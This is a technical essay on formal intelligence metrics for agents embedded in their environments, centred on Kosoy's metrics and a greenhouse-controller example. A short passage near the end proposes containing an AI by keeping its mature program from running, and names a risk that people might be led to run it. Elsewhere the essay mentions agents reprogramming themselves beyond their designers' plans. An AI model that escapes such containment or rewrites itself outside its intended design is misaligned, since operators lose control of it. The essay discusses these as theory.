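$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<k}) := \sum_{\pi_k \in \Pi} \rho(\pi_k \mid \pi_{<k})\,\big[\gamma_k\, u(\pi_{1:k}) + V(\pi_{1:k})\big]$$

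$\Pi$ is the set of all programs, and $\Pi^l$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits. Without the limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the initial program $\pi_1$, and the environment determines the agent's size afterwards. The definition needs no separate limit on computing time, because the environment also determines how much computing the agent gets done.

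Unlike $\Upsilon$, this measure can give the two greenhouse programs different scores. Let $\pi_1$ be the initial contents of the chip, let $\rho$ flip registers at the rate assumed earlier, and let all the weight fall on the last minute of winter, when $u$ is 1 if the plants are alive. The one-register program then scores 0.99 and the three-register program about 0.9997. The measure can also represent the Heating Up game, because the heat a calculation gives off is one of the environment's ordinary effects.

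Orseau and Ring point out that after the first step $\pi_k$ can stand for any part of the environment, or all of it, so the utility function can take the plants into account even though it appears to take only the agent's own states as input. They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square is one that finds ways to avoid them. The heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear. Just as the greenhouse program need not mention tomatoes, the agent need not contain any representation of $u$.

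If the environment computes the agent, the agent's choices are results of that computation. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes $\pi_1$ exercises "genuine choice", and even the programmers are part of the environment.

The paper proves little about which programs score well, but it does show that no agent does as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents a reward of 1. The environment can single out the agent because it contains the agent's code.

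### An automaton with inputs and outputs

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) adds more structure to the idea of an agent that the environment runs. Its environments can simulate any algorithm, and every part of them changes by the same local rule. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours. An agent is an automaton that occupies a finite set of cells, some of which hold its inputs, some its outputs and some its internal state.

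They prove that the Cartesian description is exactly right for such an agent if the outside cells that can influence its internal state, over some fixed number of steps, are precisely the input cells. The agent is then equivalent to a policy with memory, acting on an environment it can only partly observe. They also prove that the size of the internal state limits the agent's capacity, so there are always input–output sequences it cannot produce.

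The greenhouse chip does not meet their condition, because a stray particle can reach the register without passing through the thermometer input. If the particle were counted as another input, "change 20 to 4 when a particle arrives" would be part of the automaton's update rule, and the flip would no longer be a fault. The formalism describes a physical realisation exactly, but it does not include an intended design that the realisation could depart from.

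It also has no utility function of the designer's. Lewandowski and colleagues instead propose that an agent should maximise its *interactivity*:

$$K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour})$$

The second term is the length of the shortest program that outputs the future behaviour from the past behaviour. Interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. This is meant to measure continual learning, and a greenhouse controller could score well on it even if all its tomatoes were dead. So although the paper cites Orseau and Ring's work as a predecessor, its measure doesn't help to choose the distribution $\rho$ on which their scores depend.

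### Writing a program for an unknown computer

Vanessa Kosoy, who then posted on LessWrong as Squark, thought that Orseau and Ring's framework was too general without some constraint on $\rho$. The Solomonoff prior would be the natural choice, by analogy with Legg and Hutter. But the programmer would then have to write a program without knowing how the computer works, and Kosoy doubted that this would produce any meaningful near-optimal agents.

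In the greenhouse register, the bits 00010100 mean "aim for 20 °C" only if the chip reads them as a number and compares it with the thermometer. On another chip they might be an instruction to stop. Under the Solomonoff prior, the environment might treat them either way, or might set every bit to 0 at the next step, which takes a much shorter program to describe than a working processor does. A design that is excellent on the real chip gets credit only in the small share of environments that contain something like that chip.

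Orseau and Ring partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they suggest that one might think of $\rho$ as a universal distribution biased by everything the designers know about the world. They do not explain how to add the bias, and Kosoy tried to work out how.

In a comment on LessWrong, Kosoy first proposed penalising histories in which a computer breaks its rules. Let $M$ be the computer the programmer has in mind. A transition between states is legal if it follows $M$'s rules. (The rules let an input register take any value, since they do not determine the input.) The utility function covers all histories of the machine, including illegal ones. Kosoy proposed starting from the Solomonoff prior and giving illegal transitions a weight $p$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is 1/100 and each violation multiplies a history's weight by $p$, a history with one flipped bit keeps a hundredth of its weight,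 and a history with three keeps a millionth.

At $p = 0$ the hardware can never break its rules, so the agent is a Legg–Hutter agent with limited computing resources and still has the Cartesian problem. At $p = 1$ the rules have no effect, and the programmer again faces an unknown computer. At values in between, a good program can partly rely on the hardware but must allow for interference with it. Kosoy expected such an agent to be able to correct its assumptions about how its own mind works. It might also discover that physics allows it to reprogram itself in ways its designers had not provided for, much as a person who has learned anatomy could in principle operate on her own brain.

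Kosoy soon called the multiplication "rather ad hoc". It has the awkward effect of penalising each violation separately. If a register flips on the first of each month, the agent may learn the pattern but will still underestimate the chance of the next flip.

### Evidence that the hardware works

Kosoy's next version replaced the penalty with imaginary evidence. It conditions the Solomonoff prior on the supposition that the world ran for $t$ steps before the agent started and that the hardware followed its rules throughout. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, which she had posted by April 2013, calls the result the *quasi-Solomonoff distribution*.

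The post defines it for three kinds of model. A constraint model lists only which transitions are allowed, and the definition conditions on every transition in the first $t$ steps being allowed. A complete model gives a probability for every transition, and the first $t$ steps follow the model while later steps follow the Solomonoff prior. A dynamics model gives the laws but leaves the initial state open. For this kind, Kosoy imagines two universes with the same initial state, one drawn from the Solomonoff prior and the other following the model, and keeps only the cases in which they agree for $t$ steps.

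Conditioning on the chip having followed its rules for the first $t$ steps leads to trust in its later steps, because exceptions take extra bits to describe. A program in which the rules always hold only has to contain the rules. If they instead fail at one arbitrary step around the thousandth, the program must also specify that step, which takes about 10 more bits and divides its weight by about 1,000. Programs that never contained the rules are mostly ruled out during the first $t$ steps, because few of them would match a working chip's behaviour for that long by accident.

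The model also supplies an ontology, since the utility function can refer to anything the model describes. If the model includes plants, for example, the utility function can be defined on them. A commenter observed that scores like Legg and Hutter's depend heavily on the environments the agent is tested in. Kosoy replied that her distribution deals with this by singling out environments that fit the model. She recommended putting as much knowledge as possible into the model and keeping the universal machine behind the prior as simple as possible.

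The third version, in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, which she posted in February 2014, makes the trust continuous. The designer supplies an *innate model* $N$, an initial account of the universe and the agent's hardware. Kosoy argues that some confidence in $N$ is unavoidable, because nobody can program a machine without even a guess about how it works. $N$ describes the universe as a sequence of numbers $Y = (y_1, y_2, \ldots)$, one for each time step. Each hypothesis $H$ about this sequence gets the weight

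$$QS(H) := 2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\right)$$

$L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis in bits, $t(H)$ is the number of steps for which it stays compatible with $N$, and $t$ is the timescale over which the designer expects $N$ to hold. A hypothesis that never violates $N$ keeps its full Solomonoff weight. If a hypothesis violates $N$ after a time much shorter than $t$, the bracket is roughly $t(H)/t$, so its weight is roughly proportional to $t(H)$.

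The following example of what $t$ does uses invented numbers, not Kosoy's. Suppose one hypothesis is 20 bits long and always respects $N$, and another is 10 bits long and respects $N$ for a single step. Before the correction, the shorter hypothesis has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the longer one.

| Timescale $t$ | Weight of the 20-bit hypothesis | Weight of the 10-bit hypothesis | Which is heavier |
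|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | The 10-bit one, about 10 times |
| 10,000 | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | The 20-bit one, about 10 times |

At $t = 100$, the bracket for the short hypothesis is $1 - e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.00995, which cancels only part of that hypothesis's advantage. At $t = 10{,}000$, the bracket is about 0.0001, which more than cancels the advantage. The two hypotheses have equal weight when $t$ is about 1,023.

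A commenter on *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* worried about hypotheses like the 10-bit one, such as a universe that counts 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, agreeing with $N$ at the first step and never again. This hypothesis is so short that it might keep dominating the true one, and the commenter asked how the agent could ever refute it. Kosoy answered that an agent needs a large enough $t$ to function at all, and that such a $t$ suppresses every hypothesis that departs from $N$ early, even the simplest.

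The same commenter pointed out that a quantum-mechanical universe would look nothing like a classical $N$ and might be ruled out from the first step. Kosoy replied that $Y$ is the universe as it appears in $N$'s ontology, not the universe in itself. A hypothesis therefore has to contain both the physics and the translation into $N$'s terms, and both count towards its length. Quantum mechanics together with an account of how classical behaviour arises from it would agree with a classical $N$ for a long time.

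She conjectured that there is a critical value, $t^*$, above which the agent can use its knowledge to gain more, including knowledge about itself. Below $t^*$, the agent trusts its own mind too little to deduce anything. She expected an agent's score to change abruptly at $t^*$, but she did not prove this or give a way to calculate the value.

### Three ways to condition on a program

These weights measure how likely each universe is, but scoring a program also requires a decision theory. Kosoy treats the score as the value of the programmer's decision about what to load into the robot, which is the choice that Orseau and Ring had called genuine. Let $Q(Y)$ be a function that reads the agent's program from the universe, for example from the computer's memory at the start, and let $U(Y)$ be a utility between 0 and 1.

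The obvious score for a program $q$ is the expected utility given that the agent turns out to have it:

$$I_{\text{EDT}}(q) = E_{QS}\big[\,U(Y) \mid Q(Y) = q\,\big]$$

This is how evidential decision theory would evaluate the programmer's choice. Its defect is that conditioning on $q$ also gives more weight to universes where people tend to write $q$. Suppose that half of all greenhouses have good chips, where each register has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping over the winter, and half have bad chips, where the chance is 1 in 10. Engineers with good chips use one register, and engineers with bad chips use three. Three registers are safer on either chip. But the plants survive in 99.9% of the greenhouses with the one-register program and only 97.2% of those with the three-register program. The one-register program therefore gets the higher evidential score, because it is used on better chips.

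Causal decision theory avoids this by imagining what Kosoy calls a "divine intervention", which sets the agent's program to $q$ when the agent starts, whatever the earlier history. The score is the average utility over universes, with their weights unchanged. In the example, the one-register program scores about 0.95 and the three-register program about 0.99, which is the right order.

However, the intervention does not change the past, which is a problem when something in the past depended on a prediction of the agent. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* gives a form of Newcomb's problem as an example. Before the agent starts, another agent, $\Omega$, predicts whether the agent will take both of two boxes or only the first, and puts utility in them so that an agent who takes only the first does better. Since the intervention changes the program and not the contents of the boxes,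 the causal score favours programs that take both.

For the updateless version, Kosoy first compared two estimates of utility. Both use the best predictor that runs within a time limit $T$, and both include the physics of the universe and the outcomes of all its random events, but only one is also given the agent's program. This extra information does not help when time is unlimited, because the predictor can deduce the program, or when there is almost no time, because the predictor cannot use it. It helps most at a value of $T$ in between, where the predictor cannot deduce the program but can calculate its consequences if given it. Kosoy did not think the size of this gain could be compared between programs. She used this value of $T$ only to define a best possible program, and left open whether such programs exist.

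The February 2014 post gets a score for every program by treating logical uncertainty explicitly. Take a formal system $F$, a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. Toss a fair coin to call each statement true or false, and reject the result if it contains a contradiction whose proof has length at most $D$. The probability $P_D(s)$ is the share of the remaining assignments in which statement $s$ is true. A statement with a short enough proof gets a probability of 1, a statement with a short enough disproof gets 0, and a statement longer than $D$ gets 1/2. The expected value of a number between 0 and 1 comes from the probabilities of its binary digits:

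$$E_D(X) := \sum_k 2^{-k}\, P_D(\text{the } k\text{th digit of } X \text{ is } 1)$$

The score of a program is then

$$I(q) := E_{QS}\Big[\,E_{\max}\big(\,U(Y(H)) \;\big|\; Q(Y(H)) = q\,\big)\Big]$$

where $Y(H)$ is the history that hypothesis $H$ produces. The subscript "max" means the greatest depth $D$ at which $F$ has not yet refuted the statement that this history contains $q$. The statement may well be false, but as long as it is unrefuted, one can calculate the utility that would follow from it.

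The outer average uses the same weights for every $q$, so a program is no longer rated lower because people tend to write it in bad universes. If a short proof leads from "the agent has program $q$" to "$\Omega$ filled the first box", the inner expectation reflects the full box.

The method requires that a program's consequences be easier to prove than its identity. Kosoy noted that this holds in simple models of Newcomb's problem. When a commenter asked whether stopping the analysis just short of the answer has good properties in general, she could offer only simple examples. She also accepted that $F$ brings back a problem of self-trust, because $F$ cannot prove its own soundness and so the agent may be unable to use the full strength of $F$. The commenter also argued that the probabilities may never converge as $D$ grows. Kosoy had no proof either way but thought non-convergence would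 not matter for a computable utility function.

Like Orseau and Ring's measure, this one evaluates agents but doesn't provide a way to build them. It cannot be computed, and Kosoy saw no simple AIXI-like formula for the best program. She found this unsurprising because every calculation the agent makes takes time and has side effects in the world. She also noted a milder version of the anvil problem. If $N$ does not allow for the hardware being destroyed, an agent that discovers its own mortality must revise the ontology of its utility function, and it is hard to predict what it will then want.

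### Four flaws

On 8 March 2014, about two weeks after the third version, Kosoy listed four flaws in it. One was that a program's score depends on a parameter $t$, and the only principled choice for $t$ was the critical value $t^*$, which nobody had shown to exist or knew how to find.

Another was that the metric departs from the idea behind UDT, because the weight $QS(H)$ already includes an update towards worlds that resemble $N$.

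This led to a more practical failure in *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. Under UDT, the agent should pay, since the policy is profitable on average. Kosoy's metric generally gives the same result when the agent exists in both cases. But suppose that after heads there is no agent, and the money goes to something the agent cares about. A simple $N$ assumes that the agent exists, so the utility function cannot value the world without it, and the metric no longer gives the agent a reason to pay. *Acausal trade*, in which agents that cannot interact cooperate by predicting one another, has the same problem if one party's world does not contain the other.

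Kosoy wrote that once the agent discovers even a small violation of $N$ at a very early time, it loses all reason to trust its own mind. This is the most serious flaw for a theory of faulty hardware.

Suppose that $t$ is 10,000 and the agent learns that a bit in its memory flipped at step 5, against the rules of $N$. Every hypothesis that fits this fact violates $N$ by step 5. Those that first violate it at step 5 all have the same bracket in the formula, about 0.0005, so only their lengths matter when comparing them. Because $t(H)$ records only the first violation, $N$ adds no more weight to "the chip works normally except for one flip" than to "the chip never worked like that at all". This matters less if the first violation comes late, since most short programs that follow the rules for thousands of steps have the rules written into them. Five steps are too few to filter out the programs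 that do not. The agent also cannot use its memory of the chip working well as evidence, because the chip holds that memory.

Kosoy compared the agent's position to that of a *Boltzmann brain*, a mind formed by chance out of random matter, whose apparent memories are therefore no evidence of anything. Her original penalty $p$ would have worked better here. It applies once to a single flip but at every step to a permanently lawless chip, so the hypothesis of one isolated fault keeps an advantage.

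The danger is greatest when $N$ describes the hardware in too much detail. Kosoy's example is an $N$ that describes the agent as a human brain at the level of particle physics. Suppose the agent learns that it is a computer simulation that models only molecules and larger structures. Then $N$ was false from the start, and under this metric the agent would have no reason to believe any of its thoughts, even though the simulation may reproduce them all correctly. Kosoy's replacement therefore dropped $t$ and no longer required the physical world to obey $N$.

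## Design in an ideal world, utility in the physical one

Kosoy published the replacement in the same post as the list of flaws. It uses two histories where the first metric had one. In the *ideal world*, written $X$, the agent's hardware always follows its rules. In the *physical world*, written $Y$, particles flip bits and anvils fall on computers. The metric reads the design from $X$ and computes the utility on $Y$:

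$$I_U(q) := E_T\Big[\,E_D\big[\,E_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

$I_U(q)$ is the score of the program $q$ under the utility function $U$, and Kosoy calls it the program's intelligence. Her follow-up post, *Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood*, describes the ideal world as a universe in which the hardware cannot "break", whereas the physical world need not contain the hardware.

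### The symbols and the three averages

$N$ is still a model of the hardware, but it now applies only to $X$. Kosoy writes $X$ as an infinite sequence of natural numbers and $N$ as a set of constraints on that sequence. For the greenhouse chip, the numbers would encode its successive states. $N$ would require each state to follow from the previous one by the chip's instructions, but would allow any value for the thermometer input. A sequence in which a stray particle flips a register would violate $N$.

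The function $Q$ now reads the agent's program from $X$.

$T$ is a program that computes the whole of $X$, so it has to produce the agent's code as well as run it. Kosoy draws $T$ from the Solomonoff prior conditioned on $N$, which rules out every program whose output breaks the hardware's rules.

Here $D$ is a program that computes $Y$, rather than the depth of analysis as in the first metric. It also comes from the Solomonoff prior, but without any condition, so a world in which the chip fails in its first second keeps its full prior weight. As before, $U(Y)$ is a number between 0 and 1.

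$T$ and $D$ are deterministic programs, so once they are fixed, the utility of $Y(D)$ and the program that $T$ produces are both mathematically determined. The statement "$T$ produces $q$" is false for almost every $q$, but the formula still requires the utility that would follow if it were true. That utility has to come from $E_L$, the average that represents logical uncertainty.

Kosoy takes her model of logical uncertainty from another LessWrong contributor, cousin_it. Toss a coin repeatedly to get a random string of bits, and read the string as a proof in some formal system $F$, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. A proof of $n$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-n}$, so short proofs count for much more than long ones. Now take two sentences:

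- If $T$ produces $q$, then the $k$th binary digit of the utility is 1.
- If $T$ produces $q$, then the $k$th binary digit of the utility is 0.

This metric excludes every string that proves neither sentence. The probability that the digit is 1 is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to proofs of the first sentence. The digits' probabilities then combine into an expected utility as in the first metric.

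In logic, a false statement implies everything, so if $F$ can refute "$T$ produces $q$", both sentences have proofs, and the result depends on the lengths of those proofs. Suppose, for illustration, that a 200-bit proof derives the digit 1 from the consequences of $q$, while the shortest refutation takes 220 bits. The odds in favour of 1 are then about a million to one. But if the refutation takes 200 bits and the derivation takes 220, the odds are about even. If that happens for every digit, the expected utility is 1/2 whatever $q$ would have done. So this metric, like the first, works only if a program's consequences are easier to prove than its identity.

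The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For a given $T$ and $D$, $E_L$ estimates the utility that would follow if $T$ produced $q$. $E_D$ averages this over physical worlds, and $E_T$ averages the result over the ideal worlds that obey $N$.

In Kosoy's terms, $D$ represents indexical uncertainty, or uncertainty about which world one is in, and $T$ represents "introspective" uncertainty, or the programmer's uncertainty about her own way of deciding. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* had already argued that decision problems in general involve introspective uncertainty, because a decision-maker does not know her own algorithm, but it had to represent both kinds with a single hypothesis, $H$.

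### The link between the two worlds

The only connection between $X$ and $Y$ is logical. Suppose $D$ describes a world in which an engineer works out what to load into a batch of greenhouse chips, and $T$ goes through the same reasoning before it writes the result into the ideal chip. The two computations must then have the same result, just as two calculators that multiply the same numbers do. There is a short proof that if $T$ produces $q$, the chips in $Y$ leave the factory with $q$ in them.

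The rest of the proof concerns what happens to those chips over the winter under the physics of $D$. It doesn't use the rules in $N$, so a particle can hit the register, the heater can stay off and the plants can freeze. $X$ fixes what it means for the design to be $q$, and $Y$ determines the consequences of its being $q$. The inviolable architecture in $X$ is therefore not a claim about real hardware.

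If $D$ describes a universe containing only hydrogen, supposing that $T$ produces $q$ is irrelevant to it. As long as the proofs work as intended, such a universe has the same expected utility for every $q$, so it adds the same amount to every score and cannot affect the ranking.

Kosoy describes $T$ as an approximate model of how realisations come about. A typical $T$ is a simple universe that contains one perfect realisation. Imperfect realisations are in $Y$, and their programming correlates with the output of $T$ to the extent that $T$ resembles the process that formed them.

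The process that programs the machine could be a person at a keyboard, but *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* also mentions natural selection, which loosely "decides" on human DNA. A designer could build a detailed model of the programmer into $N$, so that the score becomes literally the value of her decision. Kosoy expected a simple $N$ to be more convenient for theory, and it also keeps the agent's score separate from the details of its creator. With such an $N$, the metric is the expected utility given that a random process for programming the machine produces $q$.

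Separating the histories deals with the flaws of the first metric. There is no timescale $t$ to choose, and nothing updates the prior over $Y$ towards $N$. A utility function can value a world that does not contain the agent, which the awkward form of counterfactual mugging requires. An early bit flip in $Y$ no longer destroys the agent's grounds for trusting its own mind, because a hypothesis about $Y$ is not penalised for breaking $N$. However, $N$ no longer provides an ontology for the utility function, which must now give a value to every possible sequence of numbers.

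### Two designs for the greenhouse

A reader of the follow-up post asked to see the calculation for a fully specified device, such as a 32-bit adder or a thermostat. Kosoy replied that a literal calculation would be very complicated. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff probabilities, and she was not sure that anyone had found the right definition of the logical probabilities. She thought a demonstration might be possible with a computable set of worlds in place of the Solomonoff prior.

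The greenhouse allows a small demonstration of that sort, though the example is not Kosoy's and its numbers are invented. Suppose there are only two physical worlds, one in which the register holds its value all winter and one, with weight $f$ equal to the fault rate, in which it flips. In both worlds the engineer reasons exactly as $T$ does, so the chip starts with the intended design. The utility is the share of the crop that survives.

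Design A is an ordinary thermostat that relies completely on the target in the register. Design B heats the greenhouse on a fixed timetable and uses the register only for small corrections. It loses a few plants even when the chip works, but a wrong target has little effect on it.

| Design | Register holds | Register flips | Score at fault rate $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $1 - f$ |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | $0.95 - 0.05f$ |

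A metric that evaluated utility on $X$ would always prefer A, by 1 to 0.95, since the register never flips there. It would do so even for a chip that fails every winter. On $Y$, design A is better only if

$$1 - f > 0.95 - 0.05f, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f < \tfrac{1}{19} \approx 5.3\%$$

At a fault rate of 1%, A scores 0.99 and B scores about 0.95. At 10%, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.945.

In the full metric, $f$ would come from the Solomonoff prior over $Y$, averaged over all the worlds where a process like $T$ programs such a machine, and not from the chip's data sheet. $N$ can't contain a fault rate, because it describes a world without faults. A designer who knows that her chips fail in 1 winter in 100 could use this knowledge only indirectly, perhaps through an $N$ that includes a programmer who has tested them.

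The program can also test its own hardware for faults. Suppose worlds with a 1% fault rate get half the weight and worlds with a 20% fault rate get the other half. A scores 0.895 on average and B about 0.945. Design C tests its registers on the first day, then behaves like A on a good chip and like B on a bad one. If the test is always right and doesn't reduce utility, C scores 0.965. The metric can therefore favour a program that investigates its own hardware, even though the ideal hardware has no faults. Kosoy wrote that a highly intelligent $q$ is one designed so that its imperfect realisations in $Y$ generate as much utility as possible, and C is a small example of this.

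In one sense, the metric rewards flawed realisations, because it scores the design on whatever outcomes they bring about. If the bit worth 2 flips, the register holds 22. Design A's score stays the same if the tomatoes do equally well at 22 °C, and rises if they do better. Fidelity earns no credit in itself, so a chip that executes its program perfectly while the plants die scores nothing.

The credit is not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense, because nobody sends the chip a signal or trains it. The metric also doesn't credit a design for everything good that happens around a realisation. If a mild winter would have saved the plants under any program, every design gains equally.

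### Reading the utility function from storage

A score of this kind depends on the choice of $U$. For some utility functions, a trivial program is optimal. If $U$ is 1 whenever the heater is off, a program that does nothing gets full marks. To measure intelligence in general, Kosoy connects the machine in $N$ to a storage device, $E$. At time 0 it contains some valid program, $u$, for computing a utility function, and $N$ says nothing more about the contents. The score becomes

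$$I(q) := E_T\Big[\,E_D\big[\,E_L[\,u(Y(D);\,X(T)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

where $u(Y(D); X(T))$ means that one reads $u$ from the ideal world and applies it to the physical one. The average over $T$ now also covers utility functions. To do well, a program must read its goal from storage and pursue it, whatever it turns out to be. A controller with a built-in target of 20 °C might suit tomatoes, but it would do badly if the storage called for orchids or for an ice rink.

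Kosoy calls the program in this version a "proto-agent". It is not quite an updateless agent, because a realisation learns which other realisations count as instances of the same agent only when it reads $u$. Kosoy thought the formalism could also describe agents that do not know their own utility functions.

The formula scores a faulty agent against its intended goal. Suppose the ideal storage in $X$ specifies healthy tomatoes, but in $Y$ a particle corrupts the storage so that it specifies orchids. The physical controller then tends orchids skilfully, but the metric still scores it on the tomatoes because the metric takes $u$ from $X$.

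The same separation distinguishes two chips that looked identical from the outside. In one, the register has changed from 20 to 4, and the program in the ideal world contains 20. In the other, the engineer typed 4 by mistake, and the program in the ideal world contains 4 if $T$ reproduces her mistake along with the rest of her reasoning. The intended design is represented in the mathematics even though it is not an object in the greenhouse.

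### When the realisation runs a different program

A bit flip after installation does not break the correlation between $X$ and $Y$, because the chip still began with what the engineer chose. Some installation errors also preserve the correlation. Suppose the factory's copying machine always drops the last line of a program. If $D$ includes the machine, a proof can start from "$T$ produces $q$", derive "the chip contains $q$ without its last line", and then derive what happens to the plants. The design is scored by the outcomes of the damaged copy, so programs that still work without their last line score better.

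The case is different if the program in $Y$ has an unrelated origin. Suppose a rival company arrives at the same program by a different method. Its chips contain $q$ and behave as a realisation of $q$ would. But the result of the first engineer's reasoning implies nothing about these chips, so they add the same amount to every program's score. Under this metric, a physical system therefore counts as a realisation because of how it came to have its program, and the right contents and behaviour are not enough.

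The word "approximate" in Kosoy's account of $T$ causes more trouble, because the proofs that connect the two worlds are exact. If $T$ would reach the same conclusion as the engineer in 99 design problems out of 100, a person would have good evidence about what the engineer will load into the chip. But the sentences in $E_L$ have the form "if $T$ produces $q$, then this digit is 1", and a resemblance that usually holds does not prove such a sentence. Unless a proof can connect the particular $T$ with the particular engineer, that pair of worlds affects the ranking no more than the universe of hydrogen does.

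Another $T$ may reproduce her reasoning exactly, and the average includes it, but it may be a very long program with very little weight. The scores could therefore mostly reflect simple worlds in which a simple process programs the machine. Simple processes raise the other difficulty, since it may be quick to prove that a simple $T$ does not produce $q$, and the logical average then tends towards 1/2. Kosoy presented the correlation as a feature of the construction, but she did not prove that it is strong enough or calculate how much weight falls on worlds like the actual one.

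All of this depends on the model of logical uncertainty, which was the least settled part of the proposal. The first metric used random truth assignments with no short contradictions, and the second used random proofs. The follow-up post suggests a third model, from *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*. This model assigns sentences a probability, or more generally an interval of probabilities, and remains well defined when the axioms are inconsistent. The second property matters here, because adding a refutable statement such as "$T$ produces $q$" to $F$ makes $F$ inconsistent. *Logical thermodynamics* continued with a version in which pieces of evidence contribute to an "energy", and long ones contribute less. These are different ways of filling the same place in the formula, and they need not give the same ranking of designs. (Much later, Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian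 physicalism*, took another route, with a mathematical operation that determines which computations a physical universe runs.)

### The Snarks and the two machines

Soon after she posted the metric, Kosoy also found that its scores are sensitive to the choice of universal machine in the Solomonoff prior. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run, and she had wanted her scores to be similarly insensitive to it.

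*Agents with Cartesian childhood and Physicalist adulthood* illustrates this with creatures called Snarks. When a Snark sees a robot whose machine code is all zeros, it produces enormous utility. It eats any other robot it sees and produces enormous negative utility. A suitable choice of universal machine gives the Snarks' universe nearly any share of the prior. Suppose the share is 0.9 and utility ranges from 0 at worst to 1 at best. The all-zeros program, which does nothing useful anywhere else, then scores 0.9, while a program that performs perfectly everywhere except among the Snarks scores 0.1.

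AIXI does not have this particular problem, because it has unlimited computing power and nothing in its environment can see its source code. An embedded program has side effects unrelated to what it computes, and it may use all its limited resources to exploit the world that the prior favours, leaving no capacity to discover that it is in a different one.

The metric contains two Solomonoff priors, and Kosoy was concerned about only one of them. The prior over physical worlds can count as part of the utility function, and the agent could even read that prior's universal machine from storage, along with $u$. But the prior over ideal worlds determines where in the physical worlds the agent appears, and nothing in the storage device can specify that.

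Her solution divides the hardware into a child machine and an adult machine. The child receives the same inputs as the adult and can at least see the adult's outputs, but it has no output channels and can write only to a "template memory". The human operator chooses when childhood ends, and the contents of this memory then become the adult's program. Until then, the adult can run a demonstration program that tries out its outputs in various ways, so that the child has more to learn from.

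The metric now scores programs for the child:

$$I(q) = E_{H_X}\Big[\,E_{H_Y}\big[\,E_L[\,U \mid Q(X, t(X)) = Q^*(X; q)\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

$H_X$ and $H_Y$ serve the same functions as $T$ and $D$. The utility $U$, which still applies to $Y$, and the universal machine used for the prior over $Y$ both still come from storage. $Q(X, t(X))$ is what the template memory contains at time $t(X)$, the end of childhood. $Q^*(X; q)$ is what the program $q$ would have written there, given the inputs that the child receives in $X$.

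The condition is only that the template memory contains what $q$ would have written, not that $q$ is in the child machine. A Snark's reaction to the child's own code therefore cannot affect the score. The adult program can still have side effects, but the child can use what it has observed to prepare that program. If its inputs show that Snarks are present, it can write an adult program to suit them, and if its inputs show no Snarks, it need not write zeros.

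The change has a drawback for hardware that can fail. The child is a Cartesian agent, and the metric ignores side effects of the child's computing and physical violations of its rules. Two child programs might perform the same calculation, but one stores its observations in a single register while the other stores them in three and takes a vote. Both write the same template in every ideal world, so they receive the same score, apart from any effect of differing proof lengths. The metric therefore rewards redundancy in the adult but not in the child. The Legg–Hutter measure similarly failed to distinguish the two greenhouse programs.

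Kosoy thought it would be very valuable to state and prove a theorem that the new scores depend only weakly on the universal machine, but the post does not include one. She also expected a bias in the "logic prior", the weights that $E_L$ gives to proofs, once the calculation took limited logical knowledge into account. She planned to deal with this by adding an even earlier stage, the "fetus", which would receive no inputs and learn mathematics before the child learned physics.

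The post also suggests a use in AI safety. A child without output channels should be less dangerous than an adult, and the operators could prevent the template memory from storing anything, so that the mature program never runs. A risk would remain if parts of that program appeared elsewhere in the child's memory, for example if people who read it felt compelled to run it. As a further precaution, Kosoy suggested letting both machines interact only with a virtual world.

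### Proofs about agents that rely on proofs

Because $E_L$ counts proofs, a design gets credit only for consequences that $F$ can prove. This is a problem for designs that rely on proofs. By Löb's theorem, if $F$ proves "if $F$ proves $s$, then $s$ is true", then $F$ proves $s$. A consistent $F$ therefore cannot prove "if $F$ proves $s$, then $s$ is true" for every $s$.

Suppose a greenhouse controller installs an update only if it finds a proof in $F$ that the update will keep the plants alive. A person might reason that $F$ is reliable and that the controller will therefore install only good updates. But $F$ cannot prove its own reliability, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*, so there may be no general proof that the controller is trustworthy. The controller might then get a low score even though it would do well.

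The controller could use a system weaker than $F$ whose reliability $F$ can prove. This works once, but if an update replaces the controller's own reasoning, the controller must trust its successor in the same way, so the successor needs a still weaker system. Eventually, the system is too weak to approve any more updates.

Benja Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism* is an attempt to avoid this decline. It adds a symbol, $\kappa$, to a theory and treats it as a natural number of unknown size. In the original version, an agent must prove that its actions are safe for $\kappa$ steps. Since it cannot prove any upper limit on $\kappa$, its actions have to be safe indefinitely. The extended theory, $T_\kappa$, has an axiom for every formula $\varphi$:

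$$\kappa > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \forall n\,\big(\,\Box_{T_\kappa}\,\varphi(n) \;\rightarrow\; \varphi(n)[\kappa \backslash \kappa - 1]\,\big)$$

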